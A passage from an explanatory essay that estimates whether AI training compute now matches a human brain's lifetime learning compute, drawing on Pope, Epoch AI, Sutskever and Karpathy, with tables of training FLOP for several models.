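| 10 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 10²² | Less than a day |
| 100 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²³ | About a week |
| Training a genome-sized set of weights | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ | About 600,000 years |
| Rerunning evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁸ | About 20 trillion years |

The search adds little to the total compute if trial runs are enough. If engineers had to rerun evolution, the search would make up nearly all of the total, whether it was shared among 1,000 runs or a billion.

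Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains why evolution is a wasteful model for the search. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation. When the person dies, nearly everything the brain learned is lost, and the gene pool has changed slightly. A developer would not train a network for a billion steps, delete it, make one small adjustment and start again.

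Developers do most of their testing on small networks instead. Pope quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes predicting some aspects of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. A hundred trials at a thousandth of the scale use a tenth of the compute of one full run. This works if developers can tell from small networks which priors are good. But the benefit of some priors, such as patience or curiosity, might appear only after years of experience. Testing those priors would require long trials, and the guess of 10 to 100 full runs would then be more realistic.

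Pope doubted that OpenAI used as much compute in total to tune GPT-4 as it did for one final training run. More recent accounts suggest that research can take more compute than the final run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing resources behind AI, found that final training runs used less than half of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last two are much smaller Chinese companies, so the pattern isn't limited to one very large developer.

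The two claims don't quite contradict each other, because Pope was writing about tuning a single model, while Epoch's figure for OpenAI covers a year of all research, including basic research and the production of synthetic training data. Much of that work would be useful for later models. If final runs took a tenth of the total, everything else would cost nine times as much as those runs. That factor of nine is significant, but it is far smaller than the factor of 10¹⁷ between evolution's computation and a lifetime's.

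Some priors need very little compute to find. Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet, the image network that began the current boom in deep learning, used two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people adopted the transformer only after seeing it work with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Coming up with an idea often takes little compute, and most of the compute goes into finding out which ideas keep working in larger networks.

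Once engineers find a prior, they can copy it exactly. Evolution has to pass everything through the genome, and each child has to grow a brain and learn almost everything again. When Patel discussed this with Marblestone, he suggested that it makes sense to build more into digital minds than evolution built into biological ones, because whatever is built in can be copied. Engineers can even copy trained weights, so later networks can start from what an earlier one learned.

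### Priors that come with human data

The p in the formula describes a network with none of the evolved priors, but no large AI system starts without any such help. The architectures of these systems already reflect decades of choices about what makes learning easier. Their training data also comes mostly from people, whose brains shaped what they noticed and wrote down. A network trained on millions of descriptions of faces, objects and motives doesn't need an innate circuit to make it treat these things as important.

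Karpathy calls pretraining on internet text "crappy evolution", meaning it is a practical way to reach a useful starting point. He thinks it both fills the network with knowledge and builds general procedures for learning and solving problems. He would like to keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects the knowledge makes models rely too heavily on what they remember.

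Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of acquiring knowledge, not the knowledge itself, which the genome has no room for. Karpathy agreed that some dramatic compression must be involved. His distinction between the two effects of pretraining partly answers the objection, since only the second effect resembles what a genome could pass on.

If pretraining plays the role of evolution, much of its compute belongs in S rather than in lifetime compute. A company pretrains a model once, and everyone who uses the model shares the result. Lifetime learning would then correspond to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text in its context without changing its weights.

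Patel estimated that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a Meta language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each training token, but keeps about 320 kilobytes for each token it reads in context, roughly 35 million times as much. In-context learning is therefore far more detailed, but Karpathy compares it to working memory, and he complained that the models of 2025 couldn't be told something once and remember it. A system that forgets what it learned each day hasn't matched a lifetime of human learning, however well it learns within the day.

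A count of training FLOP also leaves out the computation people's brains did to produce the training data. If people took one second to write each of 15 trillion tokens, their brains worked for 1.5 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 15,000 of Cotra's 32-year lifetimes. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that comes to 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that a network trained on human text avoids repeating a great deal of human thought.

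Children benefit from other people's thinking too. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives in its culture, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. So modern children learn fast partly because of schools and books. This help is not an evolved prior, and engineers already have access to most of it.

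### Comparing training runs with lifetime compute

The largest published estimate of a training run's compute is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's model Grok 4, roughly 500 times the brain's lifetime compute. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) includes the same estimate as background to a question, opened in September 2025, about whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Grok 4 was still the largest run in Epoch's data a year later, but developers often keep these figures secret, so larger runs may have gone unrecorded.

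| Model | Estimated training compute in FLOP | Number of human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

The figures for the two Claude models also come from Epoch AI, and both are rough. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure is based on comments about what the model cost to train and could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative.

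Grok 4's training used more compute than the first two illustrative cases require and half as much as the third. Epoch also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would take about five months to double Grok 4's compute and reach the third case. So if r × p is 1,000 or less and the brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, compute is no longer the obstacle to matching human learning, or soon won't be.

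In late 2025, Patel said that models were better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, but asked whether they were better at learning. Sutskever thought people were clearly better at learning, and said that models generalize dramatically worse than people.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first. He was describing the models of that time, and newer ones may do better. The comparison is still useful because a higher test score can come from more practice as easily as from better learning.

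Grok 4's failure to match human learning with 500 lifetimes of compute doesn't show that r × p is above 500, because a model can fall short for reasons other than too little compute. But if a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP did learn everything a person can, matching human learning would take no more compute than that, and r × p would be at most 500, assuming L is 10²⁴.

Even then, the product wouldn't be enough to determine r and p. An r × p of 500 could mean that the brain's rule is as good as backpropagation and the priors are worth a factor of 500. It could equally mean an r of 0.1 and a p of 5,000, which would fit a brain with a weak rule, or an r of 5 and a p of 100, which would fit Sutskever's suspicion that people have the better learning algorithm. Sutskever also says neurons might compute more than people think, which would raise L and lower the product without changing anything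 about how brains or networks learn.

Training compute isn't a reliable measure of a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI broke with its long habit of using about 100 times as much training compute for each full generation. Better methods and more training after the initial stage can substitute for size, so the compute needed to match human learning changes from year to year.

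A simple opposing theory is that lifetime compute is the main influence on ability in both brains and networks. Its supporters rank animals by the computation their brains perform while growing up, from about 10¹⁷ operations for a honey bee to 2 × 10²¹ for a cat, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 10²⁵ for a person. The order looks right, and supporters think networks with similar totals have roughly comparable abilities. If so, r × p must be near 1.

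But the theory is too coarse to detect a factor of ten, or perhaps even a hundred. Its steps between species are that large, and comparing the intelligence of a program that plays Minecraft with that of a cat takes judgment. All the animals in the ranking have evolved priors and all the networks have engineered ones, so the ranking can't show how much either kind of prior helps.

To separate r from p, researchers would need a network that learns by backpropagation and has the evolved priors, but nobody knows enough about those priors to build one. Researchers can still separate the two for one prior at a time. For example, training a deep network by backpropagation with and without mover labels, and counting the FLOP in each case, would give a value of p for that prior.
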